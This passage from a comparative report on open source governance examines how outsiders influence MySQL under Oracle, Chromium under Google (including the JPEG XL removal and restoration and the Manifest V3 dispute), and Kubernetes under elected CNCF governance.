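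The clause on where development happens confirms what Vural had described. Oracle develops MySQL mainly in-house, publishing some design documents in advance and the source code after each release. Oracle has since gone further than the clause requires. By September it was putting new code on GitHub every month, and it had scheduled live development in the public repository for later in 2026, though the governance model sets no date for that change. Monthly publication already leaves MySQL contributors better off than Android contributors.

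The powers Oracle reserved protect the business it bought. Contributors must sign Oracle's agreement, and neither they nor the committee can change the licence or decide who uses the MySQL name. Oracle's core project leads and vetted outside experts handle security flaws. They sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is common for teams that learn of flaws before attackers do. But the arrangement leaves the letter's signers dependent on Oracle for much of what they wanted to know.

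Elections are outsiders' best chance at a formal say. The first members serve two years, so a vote should follow in 2028, though only for the non-Oracle seats. Oracle has not defined the "community" that will vote or limited its own share of the seats, whereas Kubernetes limits how many members of its elected committee may work for one company.

### Who sits on the Steering Committee

In the governance model's FAQ, Oracle said that the committee would start with five to seven people and that Oracle would have the majority. The published membership doesn't give it one. Oracle (2026) announced four members in August, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Booking.com and the bank JPMorganChase. Oracle's *MySQL Community Steering Committee* also lists the chair, Heather VanCura, an Oracle vice-president, and two directors of Oracle's MySQL engineering group. Oracle has three of seven seats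 if VanCura counts as a member, and two of six if she doesn't. It wrote the FAQ answer before announcing any members, so it may have changed its mind.

Oracle also gave the committee the power to approve amendments to the governance model, so four outsiders who voted together could, on paper, rewrite the rules for choosing committers. But the model contains no voting procedure for the committee. Oracle described the committee in the model as the "final authority for strategic technical decisions", but in the June announcement as a forum for guidance that was "not intended to replace technical leadership". If the four outsiders voted for a feature that Oracle didn't want, Oracle's project leads would still decide whether to merge the code, and Oracle would still decide when to release it.

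Oracle also chose the four, but they won't necessarily do what it wants. AWS and Google sell database services that compete with Oracle's and employ engineers who can build what they ask for. The employers of the four all want a reliable MySQL to run for customers or for themselves, but they have less reason to care whether a volunteer can become a committer.

Percona, MariaDB, Alibaba and VillageSQL have no seat, although all four maintain forks and have presented proposals at Oracle's contributor summits. Percona and VillageSQL had taken the open letter to Oracle. According to longform.social, the letter proposed a technical committee that would have included companies that provide forks. Oracle also promises representation for "open source community participants" in its model, but the outside members come from two cloud providers and two large users.

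The committee has produced few visible results so far. Oracle's August announcement and September newsletter described its purpose but mentioned no decisions. The 18 November issue of Preuss's *Village News* summarised Oracle's public meeting of 22 October, which covered features for the free edition and ways to contribute, and also mentioned no committee decisions.

### What the pressure won

Oracle's first concessions came on 11 February, six days before the open letter, so the letter can't have caused them. But criticism had been growing for months, and the San Francisco meeting had already taken place. Oracle also had its own reasons to change course. New projects were choosing PostgreSQL, and a new executive, Jason Wilcox, had taken charge of its data services. Criticism and market pressure probably both contributed, but the record doesn't show how much each did.

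One clear gain was that Oracle resumed publishing its worklogs, the documents in which its engineers set out the design of a planned feature. A reader of Tkachenko's post had proposed them as a test of Oracle's good faith, and later reported the first updates since 2021. By March, Oracle's *More MySQL Worklogs and MySQL Developer Guide published* was inviting people to point out missing cases and comment on design choices. Outsiders can now object before a feature is finished, which Android's contributors mostly can't do.

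Oracle also promised to add more features to the free edition. Those planned for version 9.7, due in April, included vector functions, full support for editing table data through JSON documents, and a newer optimizer (the component that plans how to run a query) turned on by default. The JSON feature arrived in the free edition as promised. But Oracle still decides which features people have to pay for, and in the same release it added data masking, which hides sensitive values from some users, only to the Enterprise Edition.

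Oracle (2026) counted 11 accepted outside contributions in version 9.7 and 43 in the next release, version 26.7, which came out at the end of July. The number of outside contributors rose less, from 13 to 18. These are Oracle's own figures, and a contribution can be as small as a one-line correction. One release is too little to establish a trend, though none of the six before it had more than 21 contributions. In August, Oracle received 76 new bug reports and resolved only 39.

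The critics did not get a neutral foundation, a share in the trademark, or commit rights to the server's core. Oracle has not restored the jobs it cut, and the governance model does not commit it to any level of staffing. Staffing could matter more than the voting rules, because somebody has to review those 43 contributions, and Oracle employees still do the reviewing for MySQL's core.

### The five kinds of influence

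Oracle has recently been accepting more outside patches to MySQL. The first patch from its May summit, a fix by two Percona engineers, splits large data exports into more even pieces.

Outsiders have also begun important features, some of them before Oracle owned MySQL. InnoDB, now MySQL's default storage engine, started at Innobase. Google wrote the first version of semi-synchronous replication, which makes a server wait until a second one has received its data. The features outsiders are working on now are smaller or less certain to be adopted. AWS has contributed a method, long used in Aurora, that keeps very large transactions from holding up others, and Oracle plans to include it in a future release. Engineers from Oracle, Google and AWS meet weekly to work on vector indexes, according to Oracle's *MySQL Newsletter* (2026). Alibaba has proposed an engine for analysing large tables. As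 with Android, most of these contributors are large organisations.

Oracle came closest to reversing a decision when it resumed publishing worklogs under criticism, after having stopped for years. On the larger question of who governs MySQL, it rejected the letter's proposals and wrote its own model.

Outsiders hold most of the seats on the Steering Committee, but they have no vote that clearly binds Oracle. Oracle picked the members, set no voting rules and kept the power to merge and release. The committee's influence won't really be tested until its outside members want something that Oracle opposes.

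MariaDB is a viable fork, and more independent than GrapheneOS or LineageOS. Its developers write their own new versions and can still copy Oracle's GPL code. It gave people who distrusted Oracle an alternative to MySQL, but little say over MySQL itself. When the critics organised in 2026, 17 years after the fork began, they were still asking Oracle to develop in the open.

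## Chromium: public review in a project staffed mostly by Google

Google develops Chromium in public, which is what MySQL's critics wanted from Oracle. Anyone can read the code as engineers change it, along with the reviews and many of the arguments about what to build. Google started the project in 2008 and builds its Chrome browser from it. Microsoft Edge, Opera and Brave use the same code, as do products that don't look like browsers, such as Bloomberg terminals and the control software of SpaceX's capsules, according to *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* (Sreekanta, 2025). Chromium's licence is permissive, like Android's, so each company can keep its own changes private.

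Most people use a browser built on Chromium, so website developers can seldom rely on a feature it lacks. Its direction therefore affects many developers who will never send it a patch, as well as rivals such as Mozilla and Apple, which build their browsers on other engines.

### How a web feature gets in

Blink is the part of Chromium that turns a website's code into a page on the screen. An engineer who wants to change what websites can do with Blink has to announce each stage of the work on a public mailing list, blink-dev. Chromium's developers call these messages "intents". According to Chrome for Developers' *What are Blink Intents?*, a proposal usually begins as an explanatory document on GitHub, where anyone can ask questions or suggest changes. It then goes through up to three intents:

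1. In an Intent to Prototype, the engineer announces that work is starting. This needs no approval. The code goes in behind a flag, a setting that stays off unless a user turns it on.
2. In an Intent to Experiment, which is optional, the engineer asks to run an origin trial. Websites can then register to switch the feature on for their own visitors. One "API owner" has to approve.
3. In an Intent to Ship, the engineer asks to turn the feature on for everyone. Three API owners have to approve.

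The API owners are a small group of experienced contributors who approve an intent by replying "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". Removing a feature that websites already use also needs three approvals. The owners ask questions on the public list. Chromium's *Blink API owners* describes their task as checking that the engineers followed the process and that the feature doesn't conflict with Blink's core values.

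Under Chromium's *Blink API owner procedures*, any API owner can formally object to a decision. The owners then settle the matter by majority vote and publish how each owner voted. When they last updated the procedures, in August 2021, they had never needed such a vote.

Outsiders therefore hear about new web features early enough to argue about them, which Android's contributors mostly don't. But the API owners have a narrow job. Chris Harrelson, one of the owners, explained in *A few clarifications for the API owners process* (2020) that they oversee changes visible to websites and don't necessarily lead any of the code. They can rule only on what somebody proposes. Approval from three owners is enough to let a feature through, but the owners have no power to make Google's engineers build a feature or finish one they have abandoned.

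### Who the approvers are

Chromium's *API_OWNERS*, the file that names the group, listed 11 people in mid-2025. Nine used a chromium.org address, one a Microsoft address and one a Gmail address. A chromium.org address doesn't show who employs a contributor. Of the nine, Yoav Weiss signed his messages that December as working for Shopify, and Alex Russell had moved from Google to Microsoft in 2021. Counting the person with the Microsoft address, at least three of the 11 worked outside Google.

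Three outside owners could approve a feature without any Google employee, but a Google owner who disliked it could object and force a vote, and Google employees held most of the seats. The power to force a vote also protects outsiders a little, because one outside owner can make Google's owners vote in public on a feature they would rather approve quietly.

New owners need three approvals from existing owners and no objections. People can nominate themselves, but under Chromium's *Blink API owner requirements*, a candidate should have taken features through the process, have given useful advice on intents (for example, on ten or more in the past year), and be able to spend one or two hours a week on reviews in addition to the meetings. Few people can do that unless an employer pays for the time. When the owners discussed the rules in *Proposal for some more formalities* (2021), Weiss said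 that changing jobs could cause someone to lose their commitment to Chromium, and so the role, but that it need not. He worked for Google then, and he kept the role when he left the company.

Commit rights are easier to get. Chromium's *Become a Committer* requires 10 to 20 non-trivial patches, the support of at least three reviewers and a nomination from a current committer. Committers can submit their own and other people's patches, but an "owner" of the affected files must have written or reviewed each one. (File owner and API owner are separate roles, though some people hold both.) Outsiders can become file owners too, and Chromium's list of reviewers for Blink's rendering code has included staff from Intel and Microsoft. Oracle's governance model for MySQL, by contrast, gives outsiders commit rights only to parts outside the server's core.

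### Who writes the code

In 2024 Google made more than 100,000 commits to Chromium, about 94% of the total, by Sreekanta's count. Everyone else together made something over 6,000. Igalia's *Doing Our Share for the Web in 2025* breaks down the following year's commits from outside Google:

| Contributor | Share of non-Google commits, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 45.7% |
| Igalia | 19.9% |
| Intel | 7.9% |
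| Opera | 5.8% |
| Everyone else | about 20.7% |

If Google's share was the same in 2025 as in 2024, Microsoft made less than 3% of all commits and Igalia a little over 1%. Igalia is a consultancy that other companies hire to work on browsers, so some of its commits were for clients that don't appear in the table. The most active contributor without an employer in the table was Muhammad Saqlain, who made 1.1% of the non-Google commits as a student in Google Summer of Code, a programme in which Google pays newcomers to work on open source.

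Igalia's full list includes "januschka.com" near the bottom, with 1.0% of the non-Google commits, or well under a thousandth of all Chromium commits. The name belongs to Helmut Januschka, who runs engineering at the Austrian media company Krone Multimedia. He wrote much of the code that restored an image format to Chrome three years after Google removed it.

### JPEG XL: the trial and the removal

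JPEG XL, an image format meant to replace JPEG, grew out of one format from Google and another from Cloudinary, an image-hosting company. On 30 March 2021, Moritz Firsching of Google announced that his team would add a decoder to Blink so that it could display JPEG XL images. He claimed that files would be about 60% smaller than JPEGs of the same visible quality, and noted that web developers had shown strong interest and that Facebook was exploring the format (Firsching 2021, *Intent to Prototype*). Because it was a prototype, the decoder sat behind a flag and needed no approval.

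At the end of October 2022, Chrome's developers announced that they would remove JPEG XL. They wrote that there was "not enough interest from the entire ecosystem" and that the format improved too little on existing ones. Ashley Gullen, a developer at the software company Scirra, asked on blink-dev how Google had measured interest, since Firsching's own message had listed so much interest.

Jim Bankoski of Google replied on 11 November that every additional format costs browser and device makers money. He said Google had considered compression, decoding speed, encoding cost, whether existing formats could do the job, and whether other browsers and operating systems supported the new one. He suggested that websites could supply their own decoder in WebAssembly, a form of code that browsers run quickly. Jerzy Głowacki pointed out that visitors would have to download about 290 kilobytes before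 seeing any pictures, and that the decoder would fail for anyone who had turned off JavaScript.

Jon Sneyers of Cloudinary, who had helped create JPEG XL and acknowledged his bias, questioned who was deciding. Some members of the Chrome team had helped create AVIF, a rival format that Chrome already supported. Sneyers wrote that they appeared to be "prosecutor, judge and executioner at the same time" and suggested that Google bring in experts who had worked on neither format. Google didn't do so. Its own researchers were on both sides, so the dispute was partly internal.

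On 2 December Google published its test data, which AVIF's engineers had produced. Critics soon found that the speed tests had used a version of the JPEG XL decoder with a known fault, and that fixing it made large images decode three times as fast. Sneyers argued that, in the engineers' own results, JPEG XL compressed about 15% better than AVIF at the quality most websites use. Google published new decoding times two weeks later but did not answer his wider argument on the list.

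Google removed Chromium's JPEG XL code in February 2023 despite public objections. More than 1,000 people voted for the bug tracker entry requesting JPEG XL support. Matt Williams, a participant in the blink-dev thread, complained to the European Commission's competition department. DevClass' *Google's Chromium team decides it will add JPEG XL support* quotes Greg Farough of the Free Software Foundation calling Chrome "the arbiter of web standards".

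The API owners did not have to approve the removal. They protect features that websites already depend on, and JPEG XL had never been on by default. The public process let critics examine Google's data and find mistakes in it, but gave them no way to act on what they found.

### How JPEG XL came back

Apple added JPEG XL to Safari 17 in 2023, without animation or progressive rendering, which shows a rough version of a picture while the rest downloads. Mozilla was reluctant to ship the existing decoder in Firefox because its 100,000 lines of C++ might contain flaws that attackers could exploit through a malicious image. It offered to ship a new decoder if Google Research, where several of the format's developers worked, built a safe, fast and compact one in Rust, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors behind such attacks. The researchers built one, called jxl-rs, according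 to Mozilla's *Intent to Ship*.

In November 2025 Rick Byers, one of Chrome's technical leads and an API owner, announced on blink-dev that Chromium would now welcome a JPEG XL decoder. Beyond the usual requirements, the decoder had to be fast and memory-safe, and someone had to commit to maintaining it long term. Byers cited Safari's support for the format, Firefox's changing position, upvotes and survey results from web developers, and the PDF Association's recent choice of JPEG XL as its preferred format for images with high dynamic range (a wider span of brightness than ordinary pictures).

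Januschka was already at work. The week before, according to heise's *U-turn*, a developer had submitted an integration that used the old C++ decoder. Januschka then proposed one that used jxl-rs and published the design in *JPEG XL Decoding Support using jxl-rs* (Januschka, 2025). His code connects the Rust decoder to Blink's system for displaying images and handles animation, transparency and colour. He left progressive rendering for later because jxl-rs didn't support it yet, and he also submitted patches to jxl-rs. Outside contributors still depended on Google's reviewers. In February 2026 a set of his tests was waiting for review by Philip Jägenstedt, a Google engineer and API owner (Januschka, 2026, *Add JPEG XL interop-2026 coverage and decoder tests*).

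Chrome did not display JPEG XL images by default in early 2026, though accounts from the time differ. Chromium had a build flag, on by default, that determined whether the program included the decoder. A second flag, off by default, controlled whether the browser used it. TechRadar's *Google restores much missed JPEG XL format to Chromium code base* correctly described the build flag as on by default but wrongly concluded that people could test the format without changing any settings. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 145* (2026), the release notes for the version of 10 February, shows that JPEG XL still depended on the second flag. Januschka's design document probably added to the confusion, because he had planned for the feature to be on from the start, with a way for Google to turn it off remotely.

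The flag was still necessary on 24 August 2026, when Timothy Nikkel of Mozilla announced that Firefox would turn JPEG XL on from version 157. Nikkel wrote in *Intent to ship* (2026) that Chromium had not yet announced the same plan, but 22 minutes later he posted a link to Chromium's announcement. On 6 October, Google confirmed in Chrome for Developers' *Shipping JPEG XL in Chrome* that Chrome displays the format by default from version 155, and thanked Januschka for his substantial contributions to the integration and the decoder.

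### What changed Google's mind

Google's official explanation is that developers kept asking for JPEG XL. In the October post, Firsching, Jägenstedt and Luca Versari credited bug reports, surveys and above all the Interop Project, in which browser makers agree each year on features to make work the same way in every browser. JPEG XL had been a popular proposal there for several years. But two of the three had worked on JPEG XL at Google since at least 2021, and Firsching had posted the original intent, so they had good reason to present the outcome as a victory for users.

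Developers' demand can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as visible in 2022, when Google removed the code. The technical case for JPEG XL didn't get stronger either. In Mozilla's example from August 2026, a photograph of a fox took 116 kilobytes in AVIF and 134 in JPEG XL at the same medium-high quality. The JPEG XL file was smaller only when it had to keep every detail, at 1.45 megabytes against 1.76. This is one picture, and engineers had improved AVIF since 2022, but the result is roughly the opposite of what Sneyers had found. In *The case against JPEG XL* (2026), Rosato, who writes image compression software and once supported the format, argues that its remaining advantage matters for only a small part of the web's images.

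Support from rivals did change. When Bankoski asked in 2022 whether other browsers supported JPEG XL, none did by default. Safari added default support in 2023, but Google waited two more years. By November 2025, Firefox was likely to follow, and PDF files were going to contain JPEG XL images. Chrome displays PDFs itself, so it would probably have needed a decoder eventually. DevClass thought the PDF decision might have been decisive, which fits the timing.

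The new decoder made it much easier to agree. Bankoski hadn't mentioned memory safety in his 2022 reply, but in 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in the decoder for WebP, another image format, which affected Chrome and many other programs. By 2025 Byers was making memory safety a condition. Google's own researchers had already largely met that condition and could maintain the code, and Januschka had volunteered to connect it to Chromium. According to TechRadar, the library added only about 400 kilobytes to Chromium.

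The decoder probably mattered most, because it made adding the format less risky and less work. Support in Safari, Firefox and the PDF standard gave Google a reason to add it, and the upvotes kept attention on the request in the meantime. Mozilla had more influence than the thousand people who voted in the bug tracker because it could offer a place in Firefox in return. That offer persuaded Google's researchers to build the kind of decoder that Google's browser team later asked for.

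### Manifest V3 and Web Environment Integrity

Google did not give way in a longer dispute over how Manifest V3, the current specification for Chrome extensions, limits ad blockers. Previously, an ad blocker could examine each request a page made and run its own code to decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, an ordinary extension has to give the browser a list of blocking rules in advance, and the browser applies them.

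Google published a draft of Manifest V3 in 2018. Raymond Hill, who wrote the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin, warned in early 2019 that it would end his extension, and the makers of other ad blockers and privacy tools objected too. Google argued that the old system gave extensions too much access to people's browsing, and reported in 2019 that 42% of the malicious extensions found since January 2018 had used the old interface. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered that a malicious extension could still spy on people under Manifest V3, because extensions could still watch requests even though they could no longer block them in the old way. This is a good objection to the privacy argument, but it is weaker against Google's other argument, speed, because a browser can check a fixed list without waiting for an extension's code.

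The objectors won several delays and higher limits on the number of rules, but Google did not restore the old interface. It started disabling old-style extensions in 2024 and finished in mid-2025. Hill offers a reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite, that works under the new rules. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so many people suspected that its real motive was to protect that revenue. The record doesn't show whether they were right, and Google also had security reasons.

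Web Environment Integrity went the other way. In 2023 four Google engineers proposed a way for websites to check whether a visitor was using a genuine device and unmodified software. The browser would fetch a signed answer from a third party, which on Android could be Google Play. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, cheating and fake ad views. Critics feared that websites would turn away people with unusual browsers, altered phones or ad blockers. The engineers had anticipated part of this and suggested withholding the answer for a small share of visits so that websites couldn't require it, but they hadn't committed to that.

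Mozilla opposed the proposal, and Brave and Vivaldi, which both build on Chromium, attacked it publicly. In November 2023 Google said the Chrome team was no longer considering it, citing feedback. Google kept a narrower version for web content embedded in Android apps.

Google's advertising business could have gained from both plans, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why Google dropped only one. The stage each had reached probably explains more. Web Environment Integrity was a prototype of a new web feature, and Google gave up little by withdrawing it. Google's rivals had already refused it, and three API owners would eventually have had to approve it in public. Manifest V3 changed Chrome's extension system, which websites don't use, so the API owners had no authority over it. Google could also enforce the new rules through the Chrome Web Store, which it runs and where most people get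 their extensions.

### What it costs to keep what Google removes

Brave, a browser that blocks advertising and tracking, had less to lose from Manifest V3 than Hill did. Its main ad blocker is built into the browser and doesn't use the extension interface. In 2024 Brave promised to keep supporting four old-style extensions, including uBlock Origin, for as long as it could.

How long Brave can support old-style extensions depends on Google. While the old code remains in Chromium, Brave can keep it running with a fairly small change. Once Google deletes it, Brave has to maintain the code itself and repair it whenever a new version of Chromium breaks it. Brave can't avoid this work by staying on an old version, because each new one fixes security flaws that attackers can then find by studying the public code. Brave also needs its own way to distribute the extensions, since Google has removed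 them from its store.

This kind of burden grows with every removal that a browser maker refuses to accept. Leaving Chromium altogether would cost Brave far more. According to Sreekanta, Google spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on maintenance alone, with thousands of servers running millions of tests.

For some features, money isn't enough. A Brave user benefits from uBlock Origin whatever browser other people use, but an image format depends on websites adopting it. Thorium, a small Chromium-based browser, kept support for JPEG XL after Google removed it, but few websites would prepare pictures in a format that Chrome couldn't show.

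### The Linux Foundation fund

In January 2025 Google and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open source projects, launched a fund called Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers. Meta, Microsoft and Opera were the first members to pledge money. The Linux Foundation manages the fund, which is meant to pay developers who want to contribute to Chromium and to support the project's general health.

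The fund's members can decide which work to pay for, but not what goes into Chromium. The resulting patches go through the same reviewers as everybody else's. Google did not transfer the code, the name or the power to appoint API owners. Sreekanta's announcement mentions open governance and transparency only for the fund, and calls Google the "responsible steward" of the project.

Google had a reason at the time to show that other companies had a stake in Chromium. A court had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the US Department of Justice was asking it to make Google sell Chrome. In September 2025 the judge refused to order a sale. A sale might have changed who controls Chromium, which the fund was not designed to do.

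### The five kinds of influence

Google accepts thousands of outside patches to Chromium a year, and some outsiders can review and approve them. But outsiders write only about one commit in 16.

Outsiders have begun large features too. CSS Grid, which arranges a page's contents in rows and columns, grew out of a Microsoft proposal. Igalia wrote most of Chromium's version with money from Bloomberg, and Chrome shipped it in 2017. JPEG XL is a more mixed case. Google's researchers helped invent the format and built the decoder, and Cloudinary and Januschka supplied much of the rest. As with Android and MySQL, most of this work came from organisations that could pay for it, though Januschka's work shows that one person can do a lot when the company already wants the result.

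The return of JPEG XL is the clearest reversal so far among the projects examined here, and Google's withdrawal of Web Environment Integrity is another. Besides complaints from users, both required other browser makers to take a position that made Google's plan less attractive. Over Manifest V3, where Google could act alone, objectors won only delays and higher limits.

Some people outside Google have a binding vote in Chromium. Nobody outside Google has one in Android, and it is unclear whether Oracle's MySQL committee has one. Approvals from Weiss, Russell and Microsoft's other API owner count as much as those from Google's staff. But these outsiders are a minority, and they vote only on web features that someone has asked to ship.

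Edge, Opera and Brave have their own developers, releases and users, but they take almost all their code from Google and lose most of what it drops unless they maintain it themselves. Google made a more complete break in 2013, when it forked Apple's WebKit, the engine Chrome had used until then, to create Blink. It could afford the engineers to maintain Blink on its own, and it brought most of Chrome's users with it.

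## Kubernetes: elected governance after Google gave up sole control

Google gave up far more control over Kubernetes than over Android or Chromium. Kubernetes manages containers, which are packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run. A large company may run thousands of containers across hundreds of machines. Kubernetes assigns each one to a machine, replaces those that crash and starts more when demand rises. Google engineers published it in 2014 under the Apache licence, which also covers most of Android. Google gave the project to a non-profit, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). By 2023 Kubernetes was the main container management tool at 71% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, according to the CNCF's *Project Journey Report* (2023).

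### What Google handed over

Google and the Linux Foundation announced the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in July 2015, with IBM, Red Hat, Intel, Docker, VMware and others as partners. In *Kubernetes V1 Released* (2015), Google promised that the foundation would govern the project's development and keep it working on any company's cloud and on customers' own machines. TechCrunch (2015) described Google as "ceding control".

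Google had a business reason to give up sole control. It sold cloud computing and was well behind Amazon. Applications built on Amazon's own tools are hard to move, but those built on Kubernetes can move to any cloud that runs it, including Google's. The plan depended on other companies adopting the software, and they had little reason to rely on something a competitor could change at will. Darrow (2015), in *Surprise! Google gang backs Google’s take on container orchestration*, treated the foundation as a way to promote Google's approach everywhere. Amazon and Microsoft, Google's biggest cloud rivals, joined the CNCF in 2017, which gave the project more of a community feel and sped up its growth, according to Runtime's *After changing enterprise infrastructure forever, Kubernetes takes a victory lap*.

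The handover took years. The CNCF formally accepted Kubernetes in March 2016. The CNCF's parent, the Linux Foundation, owns the trademark, and contributors sign an agreement with the CNCF instead of Google. Contributors gained decision rights in 2017, when they first elected members of a governing committee. Kubernetes (2017) described this as "making an implicit governance structure explicit", since authority had until then rested informally with the project's founders, many of them at Google.

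The test infrastructure took longest to transfer. eWeek's *Kubernetes Development Infrastructure Moving Out of Google Control* reported in August 2018 that Google still ran the systems that build, test and distribute Kubernetes, three years after donating the project. That month Google began transferring these systems to the project's contributors and gave $9 million in credits for its own cloud over three years to cover the cost (Evans, 2018, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Receives $9 Million Cloud Credit Grant*). In December 2020 it promised another $3 million for the following year. Contributors did not finish moving control of the main test system away from Google until 2024. Even then the project depended heavily on credits donated by cloud companies, so a neutral owner had not made it financially independent of them.

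Owning the name gives the CNCF some power over vendors. Since November 2017, a company that wants to sell a "Certified Kubernetes" product has had to pass conformance tests, which check that applications written for one version will run on another. Kubernetes contributors approve these tests through their normal review process, whereas Google sets the equivalent tests for Android phones itself. More than 90 products had passed by mid-2019, according to CNCF (2020).

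### How a change gets in

Contributors do the technical work in special interest groups (SIGs), each responsible for one part of the project, such as storage, networking or the software that runs on each machine. A small patch needs a review and then an approval from someone listed as an approver for the affected files. Approvers can work for any employer, and Kubernetes has no equivalent of the Go project's rule that Google employees must take part in every change.

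Anyone who wants to make a larger change writes a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal (KEP) that describes the problem, design, risks and tests, and how an administrator can switch the feature off. The responsible SIG discusses the proposal in public and decides whether to accept it.

An accepted proposal then has to get into a release. For version 1.38, which the project plans to publish on 16 December 2026, authors had to persuade their SIG's leads to put the proposal forward, then get a production readiness review, which examines whether operators of large systems could monitor the feature and turn it off. *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026), an issue of the contributor newsletter Last Week in Kubernetes Development, gave 22 September as the deadline for that review and 29 September as the freeze, after which no new proposals could enter. Of 102 proposals put forward, 86 were still in the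 release after the freeze.

Even then, most features arrive in stages. One current proposal lets a machine fetch private software with a short-lived token that belongs to the program being started, so administrators no longer need to store a long-lived password. It appeared as an early "alpha" in version 1.33 and as a "beta" in 1.34, and the plan is to make it permanent in 1.38. Outsiders can follow the process and object at each stage.

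SIG leads have a lot of power, and ordinary contributors don't elect them. When the group responsible for the user interface wanted a new lead in September 2026, its current chairs recommended Kahiro Okina, an active contributor. The nomination then went into a week of "lazy consensus", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects. MySQL's committers choose new committers in a similar way, but no single company picked the first leads of each Kubernetes SIG.

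### The Steering Committee

Contributors elect the seven members of the Steering Committee. Under the Kubernetes charter, the committee controls access to the project's repositories and infrastructure, sets the rules by which people become reviewers and approvers, and asks the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) for money. It also works with the CNCF on who may use the Kubernetes name. The charter directs the committee to leave all technical decisions to the project's special interest groups (SIGs). Passing a measure usually takes four votes, and removing a member takes six.

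The employer limit is in a separate election policy, which the charter refers to for the details of voting. The policy allows "a maximum of one-third representation on the Steering Committee from any one company", which is two of the seven seats. If three employees of one company win, the one with the fewest votes loses the seat. If a job change or an acquisition puts a company over the limit between elections, enough of its members must resign to bring it back to two. If nobody will resign, the company loses all its seats and the project holds a special election.

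Other rules address the same problem. A candidate needs endorsements from three eligible voters from three different employers. Candidates may not campaign under their company's brand, and their employers may not ask for votes on their behalf. Voters rank the candidates, and the winners serve two years.

The first committee mixed elected members with the "bootstrap" group that had designed it. The bootstrap members left in stages, the last in 2019, and contributors have elected all seven members since then (Kubermatic, 2019).

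The 2025 election filled four seats and the 2026 election the other three. They left the seats divided as follows.

| Employer | Seats after the 2025 election | Seats after the 2026 election |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 |
| Red Hat | 1 | 1 |
| DaoCloud | 1 | 1 |
| Defense Unicorns | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 |
| Minimus | 1 | 0 |
| CoreWeave | 0 | 1 |
| SUSE | 0 | 1 |
| VillageSQL | 0 | 1 |

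The figures come from Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025) and the current member list in Kubernetes' *Steering*. Some changes came from members switching employers rather than from elections. Rita Zhang moved from Microsoft to CoreWeave, and Kat Cosgrove moved from Minimus to VillageSQL, the company behind one of the MySQL forks. Both kept their seats because seats belong to people, not employers. Oracle, by contrast, appointed the members of MySQL's committee itself.

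Google and VMware were both at the two-seat limit in 2021, judging by the employers that FOSS Force (2021) listed. With two of the seven votes, Google has to persuade at least two members from other companies before the committee adopts a rule it wants. The committee's rules also bind Google's engineers, including an April 2026 policy that requires contributors to disclose their use of AI in patches.

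The electorate is small. Voters in 2026 had to belong to the project's organisation on GitHub, the website that hosts the code, and to have made 50 contributions in the past year, although those who fell short could apply for an exception. Six candidates stood for the three open seats. Of 1,547 eligible voters, 308 (19.9%) took part (Last Week in Kubernetes Development, 2026, *Week Ending October 04, 2026*). A year earlier, Sreeram Venkitesh, an election officer, had admitted that work other than code is hard to measure and apologised for any that the count missed (Venkitesh, 2025, *Kubernetes Steering Committee Election Cycle Starting*).

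### How much of the work Google still does

Google was writing about half of the changes to Kubernetes when it gave the project away, and its share did not clearly fall until a year after the CNCF took over. Gryglicki's *Who writes Kubernetes* matches each change to the main repository up to mid-2017 to its author's employer. Google's share was 50.8% for version 1.1 in September 2015 and peaked at 56.1% for version 1.2, released six days after the CNCF accepted the project. It was still 52% in December 2016, then fell to 37.1% for version 1.6 in March 2017 and was 38% for version 1.7 that June. Red Hat, which sells a product built on Kubernetes, came second in every release and wrote 34.1% of the changes in 1.6.

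The CNCF's later figures use a broader measure that counts each commit, review or comment on a change, new issue, and new pull request (a request to merge a patch) as one contribution, so a one-line comment counts as much as a new feature. On this measure, Google and Red Hat together made 83% of contributions before Kubernetes joined the CNCF, and 35% by mid-2019.

In its 2023 report, the CNCF put the share of the same two companies, Google and Red Hat, at 46%. The apparent increase probably comes from a change in how the CNCF counts, though it did not explain the difference. It had earlier reported roughly 400 contributors at the time Kubernetes joined, but in 2023 it gave 2,727 for the same moment. The first number seems to cover people active at the time, and the second everyone who had ever contributed. If the CNCF also calculated the companies' share over the project's whole history,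 the years when they did nearly everything would keep pulling it up. Either way, their lead shrank a great deal, though the CNCF acknowledged that it could not prove its own role in this.

Job changes complicate any count by employer. Brendan Burns, a Kubernetes co-creator, left Google for Microsoft in 2016. Gryglicki's list of developers shows Burns at Microsoft with 992 changes to the main repository, but his list of companies shows only 166 for Microsoft, so most of Burns' work evidently went to Google's total. When an engineer changes jobs, the old employer can also lose their commits but keep their way of doing things, while the new employer can gain the commits without adopting it.

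Google still works on Kubernetes. In August 2026, in *Adapting open source practices to an AI-first world*, it named Kubernetes among the projects with the most contributors from its parent company, Alphabet. Google gave up the project's name, its servers and final authority over decisions, but it still employs engineers who know the code better than most.

### Access control, from OpenShift to Google's own service

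A good example of outside influence is role-based access control, which determines what each person and program may do in a Kubernetes installation. Early versions of Kubernetes relied on a file of rules on the main server. An administrator had to edit the file and restart the server to change permissions, which was awkward for a company where many teams shared one installation.

Red Hat needed a better permission system for OpenShift, its commercial product built on Kubernetes, and shipped its own design in 2015. An administrator defines a role as a list of permitted actions, such as reading the logs of one team's programs, and then binds the role to a person, a group or a program. Kubernetes stores roles and bindings like any other setting, so changes take effect without a restart. The design also stops people from granting permissions they don't have themselves, which is a common trick.

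In 2016 Eric Chiang of CoreOS, then an independent company, brought OpenShift's access control design into Kubernetes, where it appeared as an alpha feature in version 1.3. Red Hat's engineers did much of the work that followed. Two of them, David Eads and Jordan Liggitt, made more changes to version 1.6 than anyone else in Gryglicki's count. Access control was only part of what they worked on, but in 1.6 the feature became a beta and the standard installation tool began to turn it on. It became stable in version 1.8 in September 2017. Google's hosted service then switched off the older system by default for new installations.

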